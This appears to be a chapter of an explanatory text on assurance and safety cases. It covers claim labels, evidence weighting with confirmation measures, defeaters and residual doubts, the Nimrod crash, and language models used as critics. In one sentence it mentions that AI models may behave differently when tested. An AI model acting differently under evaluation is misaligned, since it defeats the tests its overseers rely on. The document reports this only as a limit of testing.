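Labels let readers tell an assumption from unfinished work. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, explain the six labels that version 2.0 of the Object Management Group's format provides for claims, and compare most of them with elements of GSN:

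| Label | Meaning | Nearest element in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The author makes the claim and supports it | A goal with support beneath it |
| Needs support | The author has not supported the claim yet | An undeveloped goal |
| Assumed | The author takes the claim to be true without evidence | An assumption |
| Axiomatic | The claim is an agreed fact that needs no support | A justification |
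| As cited | The claim is as true as the claim it refers to elsewhere | None, according to Wei and colleagues |
| Defeated | A counterargument or contrary evidence has refuted the claim | None |

"Needs support" and "assumed" make a distinction that Assurance 2.0 lacked in 2022, between claims that will be developed further, like an undeveloped goal in GSN, and claims that will not, like an assumption. "As cited" is close to a reference to a subcase. GSN seems to have something similar, although the table does not show it, because its "away goal" refers to a goal in another module. None of the six labels is specifically for an accepted residual doubt.

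Wei and colleagues illustrate "assumed" with the claim that all hazards have been identified, much as Hawkins and colleagues did in their GSN example. An author who has records of a hazard analysis should instead mark the claim "asserted" and attach the records.

Calling a claim "axiomatic" is riskier because it implies that reviewers have nothing to check. The label suits a definition or a truth of arithmetic. But Wei and colleagues describe an axiomatic claim as a well-agreed fact, presumably among the system's stakeholders. Stakeholders can agree on something false, as the London clinics' workshops suggest.

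The default label, "asserted", means that a claim has support. If an author adds a claim and forgets about it, a person reading only the labels would think it was finished. Software can find these claims by checking whether anything is connected beneath them.

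## How evidence supports the lowest claims

When a branch ends in evidence, such as a test report or a set of minutes, engineers still have to connect that evidence to a claim about the system. In Assurance 2.0, they usually do this in two steps, first making a measured claim about what somebody observed and then a useful claim about what the observation means for the system.

In the example of unreachable code, evidence incorporation yields the measured claim that the tests achieved the specified coverage. A substitution then leads to the useful claim that the software contains no unreachable code. The sideclaim for this substitution is that the engineers measured coverage on the executable object code.

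Evidence incorporation should involve very little doubt. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat the measured claim as certain given the evidence, because it should only state what the evidence is. Most of the doubt is in the substitution step, from the measured claim to the useful claim, so they ask assessors to judge how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim. Judging its support for the measured claim would make the evidence seem stronger than it is, since a record of full coverage is nearly always good evidence that the tests reached full coverage.

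Wording the measured claim carefully can expose a mistake in the useful one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Damaged planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seems to favour armouring the fuselage, but these figures came only from planes that had returned. The counts therefore suggest that planes could survive heavy damage to the fuselage but not to the engines. Abraham Wald recommended adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

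### Keeping evidence with its provenance

"The software passed 5,000 tests" means little to a reviewer who doesn't know which version the testers used or how they judged a pass. This information is the provenance of the evidence. For test results, it covers the oracle, the test suite, the method of generating tests and measuring coverage, the platform, and the versions of the software and its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to package this information with the results, review the package as a whole, and seal it, for example with a cryptographic checksum that reveals any later change. They call this work evidence assembly and complain that people seldom treat it as a single activity.

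If the team fixes a fault and reruns only 40 of the 5,000 tests, the results come from two versions of the software, and somebody has to check that the other 4,960 results still apply to the fixed version. If the results and the version numbers are in different branches of the argument, each branch may look correct by itself. A reviewer who has both in one package can see the mismatch.

Evidence assembly also keeps the argument short. Much evidence summarises a long list, such as one test result for each requirement. Even the DO-178C objective that "software load control is established", which sounds like a single judgement, covers every file that engineers load into the equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the item-by-item checks to specialised tools and cite only the overall result in the argument. The disadvantage is that the argument then no longer shows whether the evidence is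 complete, for example whether every requirement has a test, and fewer reviewers may look outside the argument to find out. The checksum doesn't help, because it can be valid even when the package is missing a test.

### Why a high probability is not enough

Let C now be the useful claim and E the measured claim. The obvious way to judge the evidence is to estimate the posterior probability, P(C | E), which is the probability that C is true given E, and accept C if this exceeds some threshold. The prior probability, P(C), is the assessor's estimate without the evidence.

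The posterior may be high only because the prior was. An assessor who was 95% sure of a claim before the tests and is 95.3% sure afterwards has learned almost nothing from them, but the claim would pass a 95% threshold.

Evidence can also be nearly as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby return to the oracle that engineers had validated extensively, but only against the previous version of the system. An assessor might well call the probability that the oracle is sound "high". But if the requirements have changed slightly since then, an oracle that mishandles the new ones would have done just as well in the old validation. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worthless without more information about the requirements and the oracle.

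That seems too harsh, because the old validation could have exposed faults in how the oracle handles the unchanged requirements. Suppose half of unsound oracles fail only on new requirements, and the validation would catch 80% of the others. A sound oracle would always pass, and an unsound one would pass 60% of the time, so passing is weak evidence of soundness. It might be better to split the claim in two, because the validation is strong evidence that the oracle is sound for the old requirements but no evidence about the new ones.

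### Three measures of weight

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed many ways to measure how much evidence contributes, known as confirmation measures. Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on three. The first, which Keynes proposed in 1921, compares the posterior with the prior:

Keynes = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good's measure, from his codebreaking work with Turing, compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. These two probabilities are called likelihoods:

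Good = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, from 1952, uses the same two likelihoods but always lies between −1 and 1:

KO = [ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

All three are zero when the evidence is irrelevant, positive when it supports the claim and negative when it counts against it. The logarithm can have any base greater than 1, so it is simplest to compare the ratios inside the brackets.

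Suppose that software without unreachable code would pass a check 90% of the time, and software with unreachable code would pass 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the Kemeny-Oppenheim value is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. If the faulty software would pass 85% of the time instead, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and the Kemeny-Oppenheim value to about 0.03:

| Likelihoods | Ratio in Good's measure | KO | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 95% |
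|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 75% | 98.3% |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 51.4% | 95.3% |

The check in the bottom row is almost useless, but an assessor who looked only at the last column might think both checks were excellent.

Good's measure and Kemeny and Oppenheim's always rank evidence in the same order, because if r is the likelihood ratio, the Kemeny-Oppenheim value is (r − 1) / (r + 1). Calculating both therefore adds no information. Keynes' measure can give a different order because it depends on the prior. No evidence can raise a probability of 95% by a factor of more than 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so the measure stays close to zero even for a perfect test. This makes it a poor guide to the quality of evidence for a claim that assessors already believed, as is probably usual near the end of a project.

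The same reasoning helps engineers choose what evidence to collect next. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second item of evidence adds most when it is unlikely given the first item alone, but likely if the claim is also true. Suppose tests have made a team 70% confident that its software is correct. More tests of the same kind would certainly succeed if the software is correct, but would also succeed 95% of the time if it isn't, so another success raises confidence only to 71%. A static analysis, which examines the code without running it, might find nothing wrong in 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, so a clean result would raise confidence from 70% to 92%.

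### From "passed N tests" to a better claim

Asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false can also show that the measured claim needs different wording. In an example from the 2020 paper, an analyst has a report of random tests and wants to claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is below a certain value. The first draft goes from the report to this claim in one step, which mixes the facts in the report with their statistical interpretation. The analyst therefore changes the measured claim to "passed N tests" and uses a substitution to get from there to the reliability claim, with a sideclaim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied.

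The analyst then asks whether an unreliable system could also have passed N tests. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored, so the analyst changes the measured claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

Suppose N is 1,000, and compare a system that fails on one demand in 100,000 with a system that fails on one in 100. Both will eventually pass 1,000 tests if the testers keep going, so the original claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But the better system has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 successive demands without a failure, and the worse system has a chance of about 0.004%, so the revised claim has a likelihood ratio of about 23,000.

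The words "no other failures" prevent testers from reporting only a lucky stretch. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 needs, on average, only about 1,700 demands to complete a run of 1,000 successes. Testers who ignored everything before that run could truthfully report 1,000 successes in a row.

The new wording doesn't establish that the tests represent real use or that the oracle detected every failure. Those conditions still need their own support, and the first is harder to meet for AI models that may behave differently when tested. Bloomfield and Rushby's analyst deals with the oracle and the test procedure in a separate branch of the argument.

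### Evidence for a claim with two parts

Evidence can strongly support a claim without supporting what follows from it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, somebody draws a card from a full pack and reports that it is an ace. This supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, raising its probability from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the report gives no reason to think that the card is red, because half the aces are black.

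The report is certain to occur if the card is the ace of hearts and has a probability of 3 in 51 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 17. This is much higher than the ratio of 3 in the earlier example, although the claim is still 75% likely to be false. For the claim that the card is red, the ratio is 1. A confirmation measure shows how much the evidence has changed an assessor's confidence, so the assessor also needs the posterior to know whether the claim is probable enough to use.

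Evidence that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, but only the part about its being an ace. Someone who used that claim to conclude that the card is red would have no evidence for its suit. Similarly, a coverage report might support the claim that software has no unreachable code and always responds on time, but only because it supports the part about unreachable code. An engineer who then used the combined claim to argue that the software responds on time would have no evidence for that conclusion. To prevent this mistake, Bloomfield and Rushby require support for every part of a combined claim.

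### A weak test oracle

The likelihoods in these examples are simple guesses, but in a real test they depend on several things. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) illustrate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain quantities depend on each other and each quantity has a table of probabilities. Their network contains the specification, the system, the oracle that engineers derive from the specification, and the test result.

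They suppose that the specification is 99% likely to be correct. If it is, the system has a 99% chance of being correct, and otherwise a 50% chance. The chance of passing the tests depends on both the system and the oracle:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system passes | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system passes | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby report that a correct system passes testing 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 3. Their inputs make a system 98.51% likely to be correct before anyone runs a test, and a pass raises that only to 99.49%.

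The oracle is hard to assess directly, so the analysis uses the specification's testability, which is how likely tests based on it are to reveal whether it is correct. The analysis assumes that, with a correct specification, the oracle is 99% likely to be correct if testability is high and 70% likely if it is low. If engineers test only when testability is high, the reported chance that an incorrect system passes falls from 33.07% to 13.33%. A correct system passes 99.45% of the time, so the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5.

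Bloomfield and Rushby invented all the inputs, which they describe as "plucked from the air". Their reported results of 33.07% and 13.33% don't match the printed tables, which give 13.7% and 7.6%. The reported results come out if an incorrect system passes with a bad oracle about 86% of the time, so the software probably used a different value from the printed 30%. Requiring high testability helps in both versions. But with the printed values, the original tests have a likelihood ratio of about 7 rather than 3, which makes them considerably better evidence than Bloomfield and Rushby conclude.

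### Setting a threshold

Bloomfield and Rushby do not give a value for the threshold that evidence must pass before the claim it supports can serve as a premise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points this out and says the value presumably depends on the use, including how critical the system is.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors run numerical experiments, trying a range of probabilities to see how the measures change, and then use what they learn to judge real evidence, mostly in terms such as "low", "medium" and "high". They also advise against making any single measure a rigid criterion.

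How strong the evidence for a claim must be depends on how confident the team was beforehand. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a team wants to be 99% confident (odds of 99 to 1). If it starts at 50% (1 to 1), it needs evidence with a ratio of 99. If it starts at 90% (9 to 1), a ratio of 11 is enough. Requiring the same ratio for every claim would therefore be too strict for some or too lenient for others. But a team that uses the lower ratio has to justify starting at 90%, and reviewers should be able to examine that justification.

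When evidence falls short, engineers can collect more of it or make a weaker claim. The 2020 paper gives an example with safety integrity levels, a scale on which 4 is the most demanding. Engineers who are 90% confident that part of a case establishes level 3 might, with some further modelling and assumptions, become 99% confident that it does better than level 2. The evidence might then be enough for the weaker claim, provided that the rest of the argument doesn't need the stronger one.

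### Can experts supply the probabilities?

Most of the criticism concerns where the numbers come from. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 practitioners from the researchers' professional networks, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively. Only two had used such a method on a real system. One doubted that people who understand their own processes very well can express that understanding as a number. Another asked whom to trust when two assessors give completely different figures. Some thought an unfounded number was worse than none, because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too.

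The only interviewee with a positive opinion gave experts an arbitrary prior and asked them to react to it. This probably makes the question easier to answer, but it may also bias their answers towards the prior.

Bloomfield and Rushby share some of these doubts. They consider likelihoods easier to estimate than posteriors, because it is easier to say what a sound oracle would do than how probable it is that an oracle is sound. But in most cases they do not advocate numerical values even for likelihoods, and they think experts can seldom provide all the conditional probabilities that a Bayesian network needs.

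Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic about people's ability to weigh evidence informally. Their 2022 report discusses a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it. People asked for this probability give an average answer of 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they are instead reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis, which would be sensible. But it would also mean that assessors asked for a posterior may give a different quantity. If they answer 85% here, the ratio of posterior to prior in Keynes' measure is 85 instead of about 9.

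Asking for the same judgement in two ways can catch some of these errors. The ratio P(C | E) / P(C) must equal P(E | C) / P(E). Suppose an assessor says that the evidence raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 90%, a ratio of 1.8, but also that the evidence has a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 80% overall, a ratio of about 1.1. At least one of the four figures must be wrong, though consistent figures may be wrong too.

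*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaces human experts with a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to make the estimates more repeatable. Each instance plays a role such as economist or policy analyst, receives a summary of the panel's answers, and may revise its own over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than those of a human forecasting site.

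The researchers then used the panel to assess eight possible flaws in a safety case on cyberattacks. Over ten runs, the estimates for each flaw varied with a standard deviation of at most seven percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, even though the flaws ranged from undisclosed attacks to evaluators who choose biased tasks under pressure. The panel may have assessed each flaw separately and produced similar estimates, or it may tend to produce an estimate of about two thirds whenever a doubt sounds plausible.

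## Recording challenges and residual doubt

The panel of language models assessed eight flaws that had already been written down, but many doubts begin as hunches. Suppose a nurse on the review panel for the drug pump feels uneasy about the claim that the pump cannot deliver an overdose. In Assurance 2.0, she can attach a note to the claim straight away, even if all she can write is "I think there is something wrong here".

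Bloomfield and colleagues call such a note a doubt and treat it as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. It takes effect at once and, like a placeholder sideclaim, leaves the claim it is attached to and everything above that claim unsupported. This applies even if the doubt is only a hunch, because if developers could ignore a doubt until a critic had proved it, the burden of proof would shift to the critic.

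The engineers then ask the nurse what is bothering her, and she says she has seen tubes kink under a patient's arm. The pump keeps pushing, so pressure builds behind the kink. When someone straightens the tube, the patient might receive a surge of the drug. The engineers can replace her note with a specific defeater, "straightening a kinked tube can release a dangerous dose". They investigate it in a subcase, a small argument with its own claims and evidence.

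### What a defeater attacks

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the argument fails to support the claim, which may still be true. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) also lists undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on evidence.

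The argument that Tim is a safe driver could be rebutted, undercut or undermined. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes a scenario in which the testimonials praising his driving also mention a minor road incident missing from official records. This rebuts the claim that he has never had an accident. If the game takes place outside the state that issued his licence, that undercuts the step from "he has a licence" to "he is a safe driver here". If his best friend wrote the testimonials, that undermines them as evidence.

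The three call for different responses. Jon's father can replace a biased testimonial by asking somebody else, but better paperwork won't help if Tim really did have an accident.

A reviewer may not know at first which kind of defeater she has found. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of doubting whether a formal proof deals correctly with concurrent processes. The mistake could be in the claim, the evidence, the argument step or the system itself. They therefore let authors attach a defeater to any part of the argument and move it once they understand the problem.

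Defeaters also differ in purpose. The nurse's defeater is exploratory, meaning that it is a comment on the argument rather than a step in it. It is not an exact defeater, which would be the negation of the claim it challenges, because a pump can deliver an overdose in other ways. Refuting it therefore removes one objection to the claim but doesn't prove the claim.

### Refuted, sustained or accepted

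If bench tests show that the largest possible surge is far too small to hurt anyone, the engineers have refuted the defeater, and the claim regains the support it had before.

A second reviewer might challenge the refutation by objecting that the engineers tested shorter tubes than hospitals use. This second-level defeater leaves the refutation unsupported, so the nurse's objection stands again until the engineers repeat the tests. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against exchanges in which the first defeater is just the negation of the claim and the second is the negation of the first, because everyone returns to the original claim having learned nothing. A second-level defeater should raise a new concern, as the objection about tube length does.

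If the tests instead show a dangerous surge, they sustain the defeater. Adding a missing assumption to the argument is sometimes enough to resolve it, but here the engineers have to change the pump, perhaps by making the motor run backwards to relieve the pressure before it restarts. They can then mark the defeater "addressed" and keep it as a comment. Later readers may struggle to understand an objection to a design that no longer exists, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a description of the problem and its solution.

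The engineers may also accept a defeater without removing it. Suppose the new motor leaves a small surge that is harmless to adults but might hurt a premature baby on a concentrated drug. The manufacturer could accept this as a residual doubt if it can show the risk is low enough.

| Status of the defeater | Effect on the claim it challenges | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet investigated | The claim is unsupported | Someone investigates |
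| Sustained | The claim is unsupported | Engineers change the system or the argument |
| Refuted | None | The defeater remains as a comment |
| Addressed | None, once the change is complete | The defeater remains, with a note of the change |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | None | Someone justifies accepting the risk |

The last three have the same effect on the claim. A reader who checks only whether the top claim is supported can't distinguish a pump that never produces a surge from one whose surge the manufacturer has accepted.

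People disagree about whether evaluators should see resolved defeaters. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But evaluators often have the same doubts the developers had, and can save time by reading how the developers answered them. The software can hide or show resolved defeaters, so evaluators could first look for problems on their own and then compare their list with the developers'. This order seems best, because people who start from someone else's list of objections may not look much further.

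### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers build the whole case out of defeaters. In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply this idea to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), arguing that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers eliminate reasons to doubt it.

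Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with a newly installed electric light. An ordinary argument shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. An eliminative argument starts from the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and lists what could make it true: a fault in the bulb, the switch or the wiring. Engineers then try to refute all three possibilities.

The word "or" has an awkward logical consequence. The step from the three faults to the faulty light has the form

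(bulb faulty or switch faulty or wiring faulty) → light faulty

Refuting all three faults doesn't by itself show that the light works, because that inference would be denying the antecedent. The engineers also need to know that a faulty light must have one of these three faults, which is the completeness condition again. The rule that Bloomfield and colleagues give for "or" steps omits this condition, since it lets a step make its parent claim true or leave it unsupported, but never make it false. Read literally, their rule wouldn't let the electrician conclude that the light works even after ruling out every fault on the list.

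An eliminative argument can therefore miss things, just as an ordinary one can. In another version of the example, one defeater is that all three checks cover only whether the light works now, but its owner also expects it to work next month.

### Counting defeaters

Goodenough and his co-authors also propose measuring progress by the number of defeaters engineers have resolved out of the number they have identified. An electrician who has ruled out the bulb and the switch, but not the wiring, has resolved two out of three. This score is not a probability of 67%, because the wiring may be by far the most likely fault.

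The count is a useful reminder of unfinished work, but it is easy to game. Suppose the pump's engineers have resolved eight of ten defeaters, and the remaining two are serious. If they add 90 trivial defeaters and refute them all, they can report 98 out of 100 resolved without making the pump any safer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which presumably include these.

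A team can also improve its score by searching less thoroughly for defeaters. A team that finds three and resolves them all gets a perfect score, while a more careful team that finds 40 and resolves 36 does not. Bloomfield and Rushby's software reports how many defeaters developers and assessors have proposed and examined, as a sign of diligence. Reporting this count encourages teams to search, but also to pad the total with trivial defeaters. A list of the unresolved defeaters, with the most serious first, would be more useful to a decision-maker than either number.

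### Countercases

A team that has run out of objections to a claim can build a countercase, which is an argument, with its own evidence, that the claim is false. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases for autonomous systems, recommend this as a way to find sources of doubt. They also held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates.

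A countercase changes what people look for. An engineer who has to show that the pump can't deliver an overdose will naturally collect successful tests. A colleague who has to show that it can is more likely to search hospital complaints for patients who received too much. The colleague's task is also logically easier, because finding one way the pump can cause an overdose is enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest other occasions for a countercase. The people making a claim may be struggling to justify it and want to know why. The developers of a large case may be unconvinced by a part that someone else supplied. Or the evaluators and developers may disagree about a defeater, and each side can then write a subcase for others to compare.

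A failed countercase is reassuring only to the extent that someone tried hard to make it succeed. A colleague who spends an afternoon on it and wants the pump to reach the market on time will probably find little wrong with the safety case.

### Treating a doubt as insignificant

The formal rules of Assurance 2.0 treat an accepted residual doubt as false, just as if someone had refuted it. Without a rule like this, a single accepted doubt would leave the top claim unsupported, and hardly any case could be finished. But refuting the nurse's objection means showing that there is no dangerous surge, while accepting it as a residual doubt means judging that the surge doesn't matter enough to prevent approval.

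Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say openly that judging soundness in this way creates an obligation. The people who accept a doubt must show that the risk is below some threshold of concern, given how likely they are to have misjudged the doubt and the worst that could then happen. They usually set the threshold in words rather than numbers, and use four classes:

| Class | Meaning | May it remain at the final assessment? |
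|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt poses a risk above the threshold | No. Engineers must eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and total severity | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together are below the threshold | Yes |

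Bloomfield and Rushby take their example of a minor doubt from static analysis. A tool tries to prove, for instance, that a program never divides by zero. Where it can't complete a proof, it issues a warning, and a person decides whether the warning is a false alarm. People make mistakes, so each warning they dismiss leaves some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby write of such cases that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

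A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that, on average, one warning in 50 is a real fault that the reviewer wrongly dismisses, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is

10 warnings: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

100 warnings: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Even 18% could be too high if a mistake might kill a patient, so the acceptable number depends on the system.

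In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby used the same warnings as an example of negligible doubts. By 2025, they had classified the warnings as "minor" and used complaints about programming style as the negligible example. The newer classification is more cautious, because an engineer who calls a class of doubts negligible has little reason to keep counting them.

The consequences of residual doubts matter as well as their number. A self-driving car's vision system may misread scenes quite often because there are many possible causes, even if each is rare. But a single misread frame may do no harm if the car reads the frames before and after it correctly.

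The classes don't account for the combined risk of separate groups of doubts. Engineers judge whether each group is manageable on its own, so a case might contain ten groups that are each just below the threshold but whose combined risk is well above it. Somebody therefore needs to consider all the accepted doubts together, including unrelated ones.

### What to write down

For each residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby want a written account of how likely harm is, how severe it could be, and how many times the doubt occurs. *Defeater Cards* also asks for the reason for raising or dismissing a defeater, and the assumptions behind that judgment. Reasons matter most when someone dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can't check the decision without knowing the reason for it.

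An entry for the pump might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defeater | Straightening a kinked tube can release a dangerous dose |
| Claim it challenges | The pump cannot deliver an overdose |
| Origin | A nurse on the review panel |
| Investigation | Engineers measured the surge with every approved tube, then changed the motor and measured it again |
| Status and class | Accepted as a residual doubt; minor |
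| Reason | The remaining surge is harmless to adults, and the instructions forbid using the pump for newborn babies |
| Assumption | Hospitals use the manufacturer's tubes and follow the instructions |
| Likelihood and severity | Very unlikely to cause harm, but could kill a baby |
| Number of occurrences | Possible whenever a tube kinks, perhaps daily in a large hospital |
| Accepted by | The manufacturer's head of safety |
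| Reconsider if | A hospital reports using the pump for a newborn baby |

Neither source requires the last two rows, but they seem worth including because the first makes someone responsible for the decision and the second gives people a reason to revisit it.

### The sentencing statement

Engineers sometimes speak of "sentencing" a defect when they decide what to do about it. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluation of a case to end with a sentencing statement. The evaluators state whether they judge the system adequately safe or unsafe, or whether the case is too weak for them to decide. They then explain why others should trust their judgement. The suggested headings ask them to confirm that they:

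- understand the decision, its context and the system;
- can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim;
- have judged whether the evidence is sufficient;
- have actively explored doubts;
- have identified what evidence could prove them wrong;
- have considered biases and fallacies.

The heading about contrary evidence is probably the most valuable, because it is hard to fill in without thinking about the particular system, whereas anyone can write that they have considered biases. The headings omit residual doubts, although the report's conclusion says that the statement should cover them. An evaluator who followed only the headings could therefore approve the pump without mentioning the surge.

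### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review of the Nimrod crash describes a hazard record that people closed without resolving the hazards in it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One hazard left both open and unclassified was the risk of fire around the hot-air duct where Haddon-Cave later concluded the fatal fire probably began.

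According to the review, BAE Systems gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and did not disclose how many hazards remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team then had to deal with the remaining hazards and classified the fire hazard as tolerable. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not prevent this. The 2006 crash killed all 14 people on board.

In Assurance 2.0 terms, the open hazards were defeaters that nobody had properly investigated. If someone had entered them in an Assurance 2.0 case, the software would have shown at the top of the diagram that the claim that the Nimrod was safe was unsupported. That might have made the gap harder to conceal in a meeting. But the project team could still have marked the fire hazard as an accepted residual doubt, with a sentence of justification, which is similar to what it did. The software can show that someone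 has accepted a risk, but other people have to judge whether the justification is sound.

### Confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that the format encourages this attitude. Because of confirmation bias, engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Haddon-Cave similarly suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases".

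Bloomfield and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a valid concern, and offer defeaters as a defence against it. They say developers should deliberately look for doubts and investigate them vigorously, and evaluators can add more. This brings the practice somewhat closer to what Leveson wants, although the main argument is still meant to show that the system is safe.

I think the reply only partly succeeds. If the developers already believe the pump is safe, they may choose objections they expect to refute, so the same bias can affect the list of defeaters. Outsiders are less likely to share that belief. External reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, found counterexamples to one of its unstated premises. But the Nimrod had an outside adviser too, so independence is not enough if the adviser doesn't examine the work closely.

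There is little evidence on whether defeaters reduce confirmation bias in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues explain why they should, but don't test it. BlackBerry QNX used GSN and Bayesian networks in several earlier assurance cases for its operating system, then switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. It thinks the method makes a case "more honest", and admits that this may be unwelcome to anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified. This is weak evidence because the company is judging its own work, but it has some value because it draws on a real certification.

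Checklists of common defeaters might help people think of objections that they would otherwise avoid. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a classification drawn from published safety cases but leaves testing it with users to future work.

### Language models as critics

Language models can produce objections without the deadline pressure or fear of offending colleagues that can inhibit human reviewers. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) used language models to look for defeaters in the assurance cases of two systems. The models found known defeaters and some plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. This is encouraging, but a plausible objection may not point to a real flaw.

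Experts may disagree about which objections are good. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study by Viger and colleagues, in which two safety experts reviewed defeaters written by a language model and agreed little on their quality. The 2026 paper proposes rating the defeaters with software instead, and reports more consistent results. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, and they are hard to check against expert opinion when the experts disagree.

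In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review whole assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing against formal criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes invented others or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. Those models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do considerably better.

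These studies assess what the models write, not whether their objections make a development team less biased. They also don't address who will deal with all the objections. If a model raises 500 doubts about the pump and only 20 deserve serious attention, the engineers have to find those 20, and under the strict rule every unexamined doubt blocks the case. They will be tempted to let another model dismiss the rest.

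## Calculating confidence across an argument

Once the pump's engineers have dealt with every defeater, the managers who must approve the pump may want to know how confident they can be in the top claim. The assessors have figures only for the lowest claims, so someone has to combine these step by step up the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby permit this only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. The result is a subjective probability that the top claim is true. It is separate from any probability stated in a claim, such as "the pump fails less than once in 10,000 uses", which the argument has to establish.

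### Multiplying confidence or adding doubt

In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby used two simple rules. Leaving the sideclaim aside for now, the parent claim of a deductive step is true whenever all its subclaims are. Confidence in the parent should therefore be at least the probability that the subclaims are all true. If they are independent and have confidences c1 to cn, this is their product:

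conf(parent) ≥ c1 × c2 × … × cn

The second rule uses doubts, where each doubt d is 1 − c:

doubt(parent) ≤ d1 + d2 + … + dn

The parent claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the subclaims' separate doubts, however the subclaims are related. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the rule gives a confidence of 0.

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed summing the doubts in the subclaims for steps that are not deductive. This seems to be a mistake, because the parent claim of an inductive step may be false even when its subclaims are certain and their doubts add up to zero. The 2025 report instead presents this sum as a rule for subclaims that may be correlated.

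Both rules give low figures for large arguments, even when every claim has a confidence of 99%:

| Number of claims | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0% |

A real case may be larger still. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) expect some arguments to have thousands of evidence citations and reasoning steps. Even with only 50 claims, each would need about 99.98% confidence for the top-level claim to reach 99%, and few experts could tell 99.98% from 99%.

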